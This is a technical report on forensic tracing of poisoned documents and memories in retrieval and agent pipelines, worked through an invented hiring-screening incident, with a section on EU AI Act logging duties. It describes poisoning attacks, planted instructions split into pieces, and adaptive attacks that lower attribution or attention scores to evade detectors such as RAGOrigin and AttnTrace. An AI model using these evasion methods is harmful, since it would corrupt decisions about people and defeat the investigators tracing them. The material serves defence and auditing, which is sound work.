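Finally, a clustering algorithm splits the texts into two groups by this score and labels the group with the higher scores as poisoned, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on five sets of questions, with knowledge bases of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts and nine kinds of attack. They again planted five texts per question and collected 100 wrong answers per attack. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless texts and missed at most about 1% of poisoned ones. Each trace took 1.3 to 2.2 seconds on a machine with eight GPUs.

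RAGOrigin was also tested against three attacks designed specifically against it. The first appended a harmless passage on the same subject to each poisoned text, the second appended poison meant for a different question, and the third added a string of characters optimised to lower SC and GC. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin still found every poisoned text and wrongly flagged at most 4% of harmless ones.

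The clustering always produces two groups, so when it is applied to real complaints, it labels some text as poisoned even when none is. It can also fail when nearly all the texts are poisoned. In a version restricted to the five top-ranked texts, RAGOrigin missed up to 80% of the poisoned texts, probably because most or all of those five were planted and the algorithm still labeled some of them harmless.

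### Reading the model's attention

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights from inside the model. As a language model writes each token, its attention heads (components that combine information from earlier text) give every earlier token a weight, and each head's weights add up to 1. AttnTrace feeds the context and the finished output through the model and measures how much weight each text received from the output's tokens.

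Averaging over all of a text's tokens works poorly because most of the useful signal is in a few tokens, often punctuation marks, where the model seems to gather information about the whole sentence. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest-weighted tokens in each text.

Planted texts also compete with one another for attention. If *m* tokens from planted texts all push toward the same output, the largest weight that any of them can get from one attention head is limited:

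```
largest weight  <=  1 / ( 1 + (m - 1) * exp(-gap) )
```

Here *gap* is the difference between the highest and lowest of their raw scores, before the model converts scores into weights. With five equally strong tokens, the gap is zero and none can receive more than a fifth of the attention. An attacker who plants more copies therefore makes each one harder to detect. AttnTrace counters this by computing scores on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the texts, and averaging the results. A planted text then often appears with fewer of the other planted copies.

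The AttnTrace paper reports tests on the same three sets of questions as RAGForensics, with five planted texts and 50 retrieved texts per question. AttnTrace always flags the five texts it ranks as most likely to be planted. It found 89% to 96% of the planted texts, so 4% to 11% of those it flagged were harmless. Each trace took 6 to 9 seconds. TracLLM, an earlier method that reruns the model on many different combinations of texts, found 79% to 89% and took more than ten times as long.

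In an experiment that closely resembles the hiring case, researchers planted three malicious memories in an agent that works with medical records and retrieves 50 memories per query. AttnTrace found 94% to 100% of the planted memories, depending on how the attacker had worded them. After the researchers removed the five memories it flagged, the attack's success rate fell from 76–93% to 2–7%. At least two of the five were always harmless, because only three malicious memories had been planted. The employer has one false memory, so a list of five would include at least four harmless texts.

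The planted memories in that experiment also contained software-optimised trigger phrases. `memory-311` is an ordinary sentence that the agent wrote itself, and nobody has shown that AttnTrace finds such memories as reliably.

To evade AttnTrace, a planted text has to control the output while drawing little of the model's attention. In tests, an optimiser searched for wordings that did both. Across 50 test questions, each with one planted text, AttnTrace ranked that text first every time the attack worked. When the optimiser was set only to reduce attention, the attack became less effective.

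### When the poison is in several pieces

Wang and colleagues also ran all three methods on the same material. The table shows the share of planted text each method found and the time per trace.

| Attack | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin | AttnTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements in a knowledge base | 90–99%, about 170 s | 97–99%, 4 s | 89–96%, 6–9 s |
| One instruction repeated in a long document | 40–47%, 323–448 s | 78–85%, 9–14 s | 78–85%, 19–44 s |
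| One instruction split into four pieces | 1–13%, 324–485 s | 28–37%, 9–13 s | 77–87%, 16–27 s |

For ordinary poisoned text, RAGOrigin is faster than AttnTrace and about as accurate. AttnTrace is much better at finding instructions split across texts, because RAGForensics and RAGOrigin evaluate each text separately, and half an instruction looks harmless by itself. When AttnTrace returned ten suspect texts instead of five, it found 88% to 98% of the pieces, but more than half of the texts it returned were harmless.

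AttnTrace's developers designed the split test, so it may favour their method. RAGOrigin's developers had tried an attack that needs two planted texts at once, and their method missed at most 2% of the texts. But each of those texts began with the target question, which probably made them easy to find. Memory systems can also split poison without an attacker's help, as the fragmented copies in *MemoryDojo* showed, so the employer should not assume that one text contains all the poison.

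The running times depend heavily on the setup. RAGForensics took nearly three minutes in the first row, where each search returned 50 texts, but *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5 to 17 seconds with five texts. Even eight minutes is acceptable for an investigator resolving one complaint.

### Newer methods

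*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of RAG attacks and defences, separates methods that trace an output to parts of the context, such as AttnTrace, from those that trace it to whole documents, such as RAGForensics and RAGOrigin. One method from 2026 traces outputs to smaller pieces of text, and another moves detection earlier.

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) proposes RAGCharacter, which looks for the exact planted words within a passage. This would suit `chunk-512-3`, which is mostly accurate guidance around one false rule. RAGCharacter masks only a suspicious span, then runs the call again to see whether the error persists. It needs no access to the model's internals. Cui and Liu tested it with two sets of questions, five kinds of attack and six models. They report that it balances finding the planted words against marking too many others better than earlier methods do, though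 they designed the benchmark themselves.

TRACE, Chen and colleagues' method, runs before the model answers, so it doesn't need a user to report a wrong answer first. It calculates how strongly each retrieved token would affect the model's probability of starting a reply with "Yes, the answer is:". If the same influential words appear in several documents, it calculates which tokens most affect the probability of those words, and it raises an alert if the same tokens again recur across documents. In a direct comparison, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of attacks, while RAGForensics detected 85% to 99% and took longer. However, Chen and colleagues tuned TRACE for detection in that comparison and did not compare false alarms.

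At a more balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks and gave false alarms on 13% of harmless searches. On 17 harmless searches where several documents agreed on the right answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. The strictest setting lowered the 13% rate to 7.7%, which would still mean about 18,000 false alerts a month at the employer's volume. TRACE would also have missed the false rule in the invented incident, because it looks for words that recur in at least three or four documents and the rule was in only one chunk.

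### What each method needs from the log

| Method | Question and output | Texts in the context | Old knowledge base | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | Both | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| RAGOrigin | Both | Not needed | Needed | Only those of a small open model |
| AttnTrace | Both | Needed | Not needed | Needed, or those of a stand-in |
| RAGCharacter | Both | Exact wording needed | Not needed | Not needed |
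| TRACE | Question only | Needed | Not needed | Needed |

**If the exact question or output is missing,** a close paraphrase may be enough. RAGOrigin's error rates stayed at 3% or below when the researchers reworded either the user's question or the wrong answer. In the hiring pipeline, though, the agent writes its own search queries and the applicant never sees them, so nobody can paraphrase them without the log.

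If the old knowledge base is missing, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin search the current one. RAGOrigin still worked well when the researchers added ten relevant texts per question after the error, but the poisoned texts were still in the knowledge base. In the employer's case the note is gone, so RAGOrigin's clustering would wrongly flag harmless texts. The employer would have to run either method on saved copies of the knowledge base.

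The false rule reached the April shortlisting call through the agent's memory, so even a perfect copy of the knowledge base would not explain that shortlist. As published, both methods search only the knowledge base. The employer can adapt them to skip the search and score the 15 texts in the context record, but nobody has published error rates for that version.

If the context is missing, AttnTrace and RAGCharacter have nothing to analyse. The investigator can repeat the search and guess what the framework did with the results, but may then blame a text that the model never received.

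**If the weights are unavailable,** as they are for most commercial models, AttnTrace can run on an open model that reads the same context and output. With Llama-3.1-8B as the stand-in for OpenAI's GPT-5, AttnTrace found 92% of the planted instructions in one test and 97% of the planted false statements in another. The result shows which texts the stand-in connects with the output, but GPT-5 may have relied on others. Running the stand-in on a context of 30,000 tokens also takes about 40 GB of GPU memory.

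### Confirming the suspect

Suppose the employer runs AttnTrace with a stand-in model on `call-0402`, and the two highest-ranked texts are `memory-311` and `summary-D`, the summary of the certificate holder's CV. `summary-D` is expected there, since an applicant's summary is supposed to affect that applicant's rank. A legitimate text can strongly influence a hiring ranking, whereas in the published tests a text that supports the wrong answer is almost always one that the researchers planted.

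The investigator therefore tests the memory. The original call used a temperature of 0.2 and no seed, so a single rerun could differ by chance. Twenty runs of each version give the following invented results:

| Context | Runs that rank D above A |
|---|---|
| Complete, as recorded | 19 of 20 |
| Without one harmless chunk | 19 of 20 |
| Without `memory-311` | 3 of 20 |
| Without `memory-311` and all eight chunks | 3 of 20 |

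The second row shows that removing an arbitrary text doesn't change the ranking. The last row is the no-text check, except that it keeps the applicants' summaries because this call needs them. Even without the memory or the guidance, the model prefers the certificate holder in 3 of 20 runs, so the memory explains most but not all of the effect.

The sign of a successful trace is that the specific error goes away once the traced texts are removed, even if the new answer is also wrong. In the RAGForensics study, Zhang and colleagues removed the texts they had traced and asked the questions again. The system gave the attacker's answer in at most 12% of cases, but the right answer in only 40% to 84%.

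If the ranking had stayed the same without the memory, that would not have ruled it out as a cause, because another text in the context might have contained the same false rule. When Wang and colleagues ranked texts by removing them one at a time, they found only 13% to 34% of the planted ones. The investigator should instead remove all the suspect texts together and, if the error disappears, put them back one by one.

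Confirming that a text influenced the output doesn't prove that the text was false or malicious. The RAGOrigin paper warns that an attacker could report correct outputs as wrong to get harmless texts deleted, and it recommends that a person check each case. A rejected applicant could likewise try to get a legitimate hiring rule deleted because it counted against them. The employer should therefore ask its hiring managers whether the certificate rule exists, and block the memory from further use but keep a copy as evidence.

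The managers say nobody ever set such a rule. The investigator then repeats the procedure on the 5 March call that composed the memory. The candidates for that call include `chunk-512-3`.

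## Finding the step that caused the outcome and everything else the poison reached

Suppose the tests on the invented employer's 5 March session confirm that `chunk-512-3` produced the false memory. Each test examined a single model call, but a screening has 12. A retrieved text can affect the result directly, when the call that produces the result reads it, or indirectly, by changing what an earlier step writes or decides.

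On 5 March, for example, the false paragraph led the model to write "experience requirement met" in `summary-6021`. If a later ranking call receives both the paragraph and that summary, removing the paragraph from the ranking call may change nothing, because the summary still contains the claim. To measure the paragraph's whole effect, the investigator has to remove it from the earlier call and rerun everything that follows. But the later steps also vary by chance, which makes it hard to tell which step mattered.

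### Scoring the steps of a run

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, works through the problem on a constructed chain of four steps, each of which outputs 0 or 1:

- Step 0 is a coin flip that nothing else uses.
- Step 1 is a retrieval, also decided by a coin flip.
- Step 2 is another unused coin flip.
- Step 3 is a tool call that copies the retrieval's value with 90% probability and reverses it otherwise.

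The outcome is half the retrieval's value plus half the tool call's value. In the recorded run, the steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1. To score a step, Mahale redraws its value at random many times, reruns the later steps each time, and subtracts the recorded outcome from the average new outcome.

If the later steps use new random numbers, redrawing the retrieval gives an average outcome of 0.5 and a score of -0.50. Redrawing step 0 also gives a score of -0.50, because the retrieval comes later and is redrawn too. Mahale proves that these two scores are equal for every possible run of this chain, so no number of reruns can distinguish the unused step 0 from the decisive retrieval.

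Reusing the original random numbers in the later steps fixes this, because those steps then change only if their inputs change. Step 0 then scores 0, and the retrieval still scores -0.50. A further calculation changes the retrieval but holds the tool call to its recorded output, which isolates the retrieval's direct effect.

| Step | New randomness in later steps | Original randomness in later steps | Direct effect |
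|---|---|---|---|
| 0, unused | -0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, retrieval | -0.50 | -0.50 | -0.25 |
| 2, unused | -0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | -0.05 | -0.05 | -0.05 |

Half of the retrieval's effect is therefore direct, and half comes from its influence on the tool call.

Even with the original randomness, a score of zero doesn't prove a step was harmless. On about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval's value. The rerun keeps that reversal, so a retrieval of 1 leads to a tool call of 0, and a retrieval of 0 leads to a tool call of 1. The outcome is 0.5 either way, so the retrieval scores exactly 0, although its direct effect has a size of 0.25. The effects cancel exactly only when the two paths have equal weight. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the score on such a run would have a size of 0.10, which is still misleadingly small.

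A step also scores zero if redrawing it always gives the same output. In the employer's case, a search of an unchanged index can return the same eight chunks every time, so the investigator has to replace the retrieved text instead of repeating the search. Mahale recommends checking how often the redraw changed the step's output before interpreting any zero.

Percentages can also mislead when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. For example, a chunk might raise an applicant's score but also cause a later check to flag the application. In one of Mahale's examples, the indirect effect is 133% of the total effect. An investigator should report the direct and indirect effects separately, with their signs.

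### Where the outcome was settled and what made the difference

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lets later steps use new random numbers and solves the problem of unused steps by selecting the latest step whose redraw still has a statistically clear effect on the outcome. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent reads a message with a planted instruction, decides to give a refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. The method selects the decision, because the outcome is already settled by the time the agent calls the refund tool.

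Mahale applied both methods to 60 simulated runs of the four-step chain. Shah's rule identified the tool call every time. Under the original randomness, the retrieval had the largest score in 52 runs, so the two methods gave different results in those runs.

Both answers are correct. Shah's rule finds the point where the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale's measure finds the step whose own action changed the outcome. In the hiring case, the outcome probably became inevitable at the ranking call on 2 April, which is a good place to add a human check. To remove the poison, the employer needs to know which input changed the outcome, and that leads back to the memory.

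Sometimes two inputs cause an error only in combination. Candidate D's high rank depended on both the memory with the false rule and the CV summary that listed the certificate. Removing either would lower D's rank, so testing them one at a time attributes the whole effect to each. Shah also computes Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over many combinations of kept and redrawn steps. In a constructed case where the failure required two steps, those steps had values of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step had a value near zero.

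All these results come from constructed models with known answers, and Shah's demonstrations also used simulated tools. Mahale planned to use a live pipeline to test whether the details that monitoring software displays, such as a step's duration or output length, point to the steps that caused a decision. No suitable pipeline was available, so Mahale published the plan without running the test. Nobody yet knows how often either method would find the right step in a pipeline like the employer's.

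### What a replay needs from the log

An appendix to Mahale's paper derives logging requirements from these calculations. The spans described earlier already record several of the required items, including the order of steps, their inputs and outputs, and the model version. The table lists the required items that the spans don't record.

| Extra record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A key that reproduces each random choice | Later steps can't reuse their original randomness, so an unused step can look decisive |
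| The model's probabilities for the words it could have chosen | More of the later choices change by chance |
| Details of the server, such as its chips, software versions and numerical precision | A change in the output may come from the equipment |
| Whether each tool is safe to run again | A replay might send a second rejection email |
| The outside data a tool read, and when | The replay may read different data from the original run |
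| A fixed rule for judging the outcome, with no model involved | The judge's own variation gets mixed into the result |

The key must depend only on the run, the step and the number of the repeat. If it depended on how many random numbers the software had already used, a replay that took one extra step would get different numbers from then on. Such keys add no overhead if engineers design them in from the start, but nobody can add them to a run afterwards. The word probabilities take the most resources to record.

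The replay software should block calls to any tool that isn't safe to repeat, and record each blocked call. An altered run may call such a tool with new arguments, so the log will have no result to reuse. The investigator then has to stop the replay there or use a simulated tool, and say so in the findings.

The ranking call of 2 April had no seed, so the earlier test could only compare averages over repeated runs. It showed that the memory made the wrong ranking much more likely, but it could not show what the model would have done on 2 April if the memory had been missing and everything else had been the same.

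### Why the same seed can give a different run

A model can give different replies to the same prompt even with a temperature of zero and a fixed seed. Mahale cites a measurement by Thinking Machines Lab, which sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. The server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch slightly changes the arithmetic, which can change the word the model picks when two are nearly tied. With software that does the same arithmetic at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

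With agents, random tool failures can also make a rerun differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) measured this effect in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They saved a simulated task at 24 points, restored each saved copy with the original seed, and continued it with a fixed script instead of a language model. When 5% of tool calls failed, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original. When 20% failed, 20 did.

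The restored copies differed from the original run because the original had already used some of its random numbers before the save, while each copy started again from the first. Saving the position in the random number sequence removed every difference. Copies restored from the same save always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was accurate. The task's final result never changed either, because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded. Before removing anything, an investigator should therefore check an unedited replay step by step against the original record.

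Pakhomov and Nijkamp also re-sent requests to a model hosted by another company, using the same seed each time. None of the four replies matched the original, but a model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 of its calls. Four replies is a small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed. An employer that uses a hosted model should still assume that exact replay is impossible until it has tested the model.

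Once the investigator changes the context, later steps can differ even if the randomness is perfectly controlled. To choose a word, the software lays out the candidate words along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the one where a random number lands. Removing a memory changes the probabilities and moves the boundaries, so the same number can land on a different word. In Mahale's simulations with a moderate shift in probabilities, the best possible method kept the same choice 82% of the time. Reusing the random number kept it at most 63% of the time with 32 possible words, and as little as 0.4% of the time with larger vocabularies of up to 100,000. The best method needs the original word probabilities, so the log should include them. Mahale has not tested this method on a language model.

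### How well language models find the faulty step

Replaying every step takes time, so many researchers instead give a language model the record of a failed run and ask which step went wrong. They often test this on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents. The correct answer for each run is the earliest step whose error caused the failure, so a method that looks for the step after which failure was unavoidable would often be marked wrong.

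*AgenTracer* (2025) reports that the leading reasoning models of the time were generally less than 10% accurate. It created training examples by replaying runs and inserting errors, and the small model trained on them beat much larger ones by up to 18.18%.

Newer general models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these shares of correctly identified steps:

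| Model | Short runs (average 9 steps) | Long runs (average 29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |

A screening with 26 spans is closer to the long runs, where even the best model was wrong more often than right. The percentages imply only 28 long runs, so the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is one run. The models were better at naming the responsible agent, which they did correctly in 57% to 82% of long runs.

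The study also found that small open models contain more information about which step caused a failure than their answers show. When asked directly, a model with 7 billion parameters named the right step in at most 14% of short runs. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity found it in 48%. To use this method, an employer would need access to the model's weights and a set of failed runs with known causes.

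High benchmark scores can also mislead, because inserted errors can leave marks that real poisoning does not. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run to some point and then inserting an error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, all from a text-game agent. GPT-4.1 found 59% of the errors and Claude Sonnet 5 57%. A basic word classifier that read each step on its own found all of them, because the inserted errors had recognisable wording. In nearly all these runs, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped at the error. Models trained on these examples scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

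In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) report the closest test to the hiring case. They changed one fact in an otherwise relevant document, let an agent continue searching, and tested several methods for identifying which search had introduced the error. In 51 failed runs with the error in the second search, a language model identified that search 49% of the time. Repeating one search at a time on clean documents, with the other results held fixed, identified it 59% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agent was also allowed to redo its later searches, the repetition method succeeded only 14% of the time. All these methods received the correct answer to the question, which a real investigator may not have.

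The employer can therefore use a language model to suggest steps to test, but should confirm each suggestion by replaying the run with the model version that made the original decision. In one setting on a simulated shopping site, *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) found that repairs chosen by replaying runs with the agent's own model raised the agent's reward by 0.17, compared with 0.10 for repairs chosen using another model.

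### Following the false paragraph forward

Once the investigator knows the source, they can search forward from the false paragraph to everything it reached. In the invented case, a search of the retrieval spans for `chunk-512-3` finds 412 screenings. The records of the assembled contexts show that the chunk reached a model in 390 of these screenings and that the framework dropped it in the other 22.

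The pipeline saves one memory per screening, so the 390 screenings also saved 390 memories. The investigator reads them with a model's help and finds that 14 contain all or part of the false rule. The search then continues from those 14:

```
items = {chunk-512-3}
repeat until no new screenings appear:
    screenings = those with any of items in a model's context
    memories   = everything those screenings saved
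    items      = items + memories with any part of the false rule
```

| Round | How the false rule arrived | New screenings | Memories saved | Memories with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chunk | 390 | 390 | 14 |
| 2 | One of the 14 memories | 617 | 617 | 9 |
| 3 | One of the 9 later memories | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,091 | 1,091 | 23 |

The employer now has 1,091 screenings to examine instead of 29,000. A search for the chunk alone would have missed 701 of them, including the one that led to the April complaint. The investigator should repeat the search after blocking the 23 memories, because the pipeline kept running during the investigation.

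### Marking too much or too little

This search depends on deciding which memories to follow. The simplest rule would follow every memory saved by an affected screening, regardless of its content. That rule misses little, but the number of marked memories grows quickly. If two later screenings loaded each marked memory and each screening saved a new one, the original 390 would lead to 780 more, then 1,560, then 3,120. After a few rounds, the marks would cover much of the store and no longer help anyone decide what to delete. The survey by Wang and colleagues calls similar links "candidate" links because they show only that one text may have contributed to another.

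*MemLineage* tracks memories to block dangerous actions. It labels each memory with the trustworthiness of its sources, using either the simple rule or weighted links. In the weighted version, a second model estimates each source's influence on the new memory as a weight from 0 to 1, and the memory inherits a source's distrust label only if that weight exceeds a threshold.

Weighted links can fail to track poison through repeated rewrites. In one simulation, the link weights started at 0.9 and fell by 30% at each step, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label survived three rewrites but disappeared at the fifth, and the software then treated the memory as trusted. Keeping the label through five rewrites required a threshold of 0.1. An attacker can also try to keep the weight low, for example by surrounding the poison with trustworthy text that seems more influential.

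The label also disappears if the software never records the source. When a test agent saved a memory without naming its parent, and there had been no search just before, *MemLineage* treated the memory as trusted by default. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on memories without parents. It stopped the attack but also blocked one of four harmless tasks, in which a user had saved an instruction directly.

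When software used the simple rule to decide which actions to block, it blocked all 13 legitimate actions whose contexts mixed trusted and untrusted text. Checking the source of each argument, such as the recipient of a payment, allowed nine of them and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied. These tests used scripted agents and preset weights, so they show how the rules behave but not how accurately a real model would judge influence.

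In the hiring case, extra marks add little work. At 40 tokens each, the 390 memories from the first round total only 15,600 tokens, so the employer can collect candidates with the simple rule and then read each one. This works because the investigator already knows the false rule. Some of the other memories may contain a fragment that nobody recognised, so it's also worth following a random sample of them for another round.

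### Whose result changed

Most of the 1,091 screenings probably ended the same way they would have without the poison. Running each one in full 20 times with the poison and 20 times without it would take about 524,000 model calls, more than two months of the employer's normal volume. The false rule helps only people with the certificate, so the employer can narrow the search. In the invented case, summaries from the affected screenings went into 212 shortlists, 37 of which include a certificate holder.

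For each of the 37 shortlists, the investigator removes the poisoned items, rewrites the affected summaries because they may repeat the false rule, and reruns the ranking. Suppose the order changes consistently in 11 of them. The investigator should also rerun a sample of the other 175, in case the false paragraph affected their rankings unexpectedly.

The people who lost out may not appear among the 1,091 affected screenings. Candidate A, with six years of experience, could have had an accurate summary and still lost a place to a certificate holder. The employer should therefore notify everyone who ranked too low in the 11 shortlists and offer them a new review by a person. Notifying only applicants whose screenings contained the false rule would include many who benefited from it and miss some who were harmed.

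### Removing what remains

The employer first blocks the 23 memories, keeping copies as evidence, and checks that the chunk is gone from the knowledge base, its search index and any caches. In *MemLineage*, deleting a memory adds a signed marker to the log with the memory's identifier and the reason for deletion, and leaves the original entry in place. A later investigator can see that the memory existed and why it was removed. If a memory also contains useful guidance, the employer can write a corrected version from sources it has checked.

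Cleaning the memory store may not remove everything the poison left behind. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, inserted errors into 144 conversations and tracked how the errors persisted. An error could survive in the assistant's memory or in the user's next questions, because people build on what the assistant tells them. Repairing the memory alone reduced the remaining error by 70.2%, repairing the questions alone reduced it by 27.5%, and repairing both reduced it by 98.3%.

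In the hiring case, a recruiter's request corresponds to a user's question. A recruiter who has read several summaries may now believe the certificate rule and type it into the next job's instructions. The employer should correct the summaries in applicants' files, tell recruiters that the rule is false, and search recent notes and requests for the rule in any wording, because text that a recruiter types from memory has no recorded link to `chunk-512-3`.

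Xiao and colleagues also found that an error could disappear from an assistant's ordinary replies and still come up when someone asked about it directly. After the clean-up, the employer should therefore start new sessions and ask whether the certificate counts as experience. If the answer is still yes, the investigator can find the next item to trace in the context record for that answer.

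## What the EU AI Act says about logs, and who must keep them

The invented employer could trace the false rule because it had chosen to keep detailed records. The EU's AI Act will make some logging compulsory for systems like the employer's, with duties divided between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. These definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. An employer that built and used its own screening pipeline would be both provider and deployer.

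Suppose instead that the employer licenses the pipeline from a software company, which runs the retriever, the memory store and the framework on its own servers. The employer writes the hiring guidance in its own document system, and the pipeline copies it from there. For each model call, the pipeline sends the context to a third company, the model vendor, which hosts the model. The software company is then the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the model vendor is a supplier.

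The logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. A provider can exempt a listed system by documenting that it poses no significant risk, but the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a pipeline that scores applicants is very unlikely to qualify.

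### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The law followed Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June. It is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July. Guides written before then may still give the August date.

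| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 86, the right to an explanation of a decision |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging and related duties for Annex III systems, such as hiring software |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for Annex I systems, which are products such as medical devices or their safety components |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

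Many private systems will stay exempt after these dates. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An explanatory recital extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. If the software company sold its first pipeline in November 2027, it could sell the same design to other employers in 2029 without meeting the logging duties. AI software changes often, so the exemption may not last long, but the amending law doesn't specify whether a new model or retriever counts as a significant change.

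The invented incident is set in spring 2026, before any of these provisions applied. If the same events took place in spring 2028, with a pipeline that first went on sale that January, all the duties below would apply.

### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The software itself must be able to record events, so a system that relied on an engineer to write log entries by hand would not comply.

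The log must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. Article 12(2) requires the software to be able to record events relevant to three tasks:

- **Identifying risks and major changes.** The risks are to health, safety or fundamental rights. A major change is one that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose.
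- **Monitoring by the provider** after the system goes on sale.
- **Monitoring by the deployer** while it uses the system.

A false memory that changes rankings across hundreds of screenings could be relevant to all three tasks. But the article does not mention prompts, retrieved text or memories, and lawyers and engineers disagree about how much detail it requires.

Article 12(3) lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Those systems must be able to record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for hiring software, where the closest equivalents would be the version of the knowledge base and the chunks that a search returned.

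The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires the provider's instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. For the screening pipeline, the instructions should explain how the employer can export a trace and what a field such as "left out" means. Otherwise, the employer might assume that `memory-207` had reached the model on 2 April.

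### Six months, for logs under a company's control

Providers and deployers have almost identical duties to keep logs. Article 19, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, covers providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers. Both must keep the system's automatically generated logs, to the extent that those logs are under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

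Six months is a minimum, and it would have been too short for the November complaint in the earlier example. The Act doesn't say how to work out a longer period. A sensible starting point for hiring is the time applicants have to bring a legal claim, which varies between countries.

Financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules must keep these logs with the records they hold under financial services law. If the employer were a bank, it would need to add the screening logs to those records.

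A retention policy is not enough if nobody has applied it to the pipeline. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that most mid-sized companies have such policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the particular AI system and that somebody knows how to retrieve its logs. The employer could check this by asking a recruiter's manager to produce the record of one screening from five months ago.

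A provider must also give an authority access to logs if the authority makes a reasoned request, but only to logs the provider controls (Article 21(2), in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*). Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate with authorities. A national equality body that suspects discrimination can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems. Under the amended Article 77, that authority must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary.

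### Monitoring and serious incidents

The employer must monitor the pipeline's performance according to the provider's instructions. To the extent it controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. The hiring guidance, including the contractor's note, fits this definition, so the employer is responsible for its quality.

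If the employer has reason to think that normal use of the pipeline may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the pipeline and, without undue delay, inform the authority and the provider or distributor. For a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

A wrong ranking is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the outcomes in the definition: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The false certificate rule might qualify if it amounted to unlawful discrimination, for example because nearly all certificate holders were men and the employer could not justify the rule. To find out, the employer would need to know which shortlists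 the rule changed and who lost a place.

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider may submit an incomplete first report. If the employer recognised the incident on 20 April, the report would be due by 5 May, which leaves little time to search for logs across three companies.

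The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Deleting the 23 false memories could be such a change. The provider should therefore suspend the pipeline, copy the memory store and inform the authorities before deleting the false memories or cleaning anything else.

Article 72 also requires providers to have a continuing monitoring system, with a written plan, to collect and review customers' experience. This could reveal poisoning that no single employer would recognise. If a shared library of job descriptions contained the false paragraph, the software company could compare retrieval records from all its customers. The European Commission must publish guidance on these plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. A recital in the EUR-Lex text describes the template as voluntary.

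### The applicant's right to an explanation

Under Article 86, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the rejected applicant can ask the employer for a clear and meaningful explanation, which must cover the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

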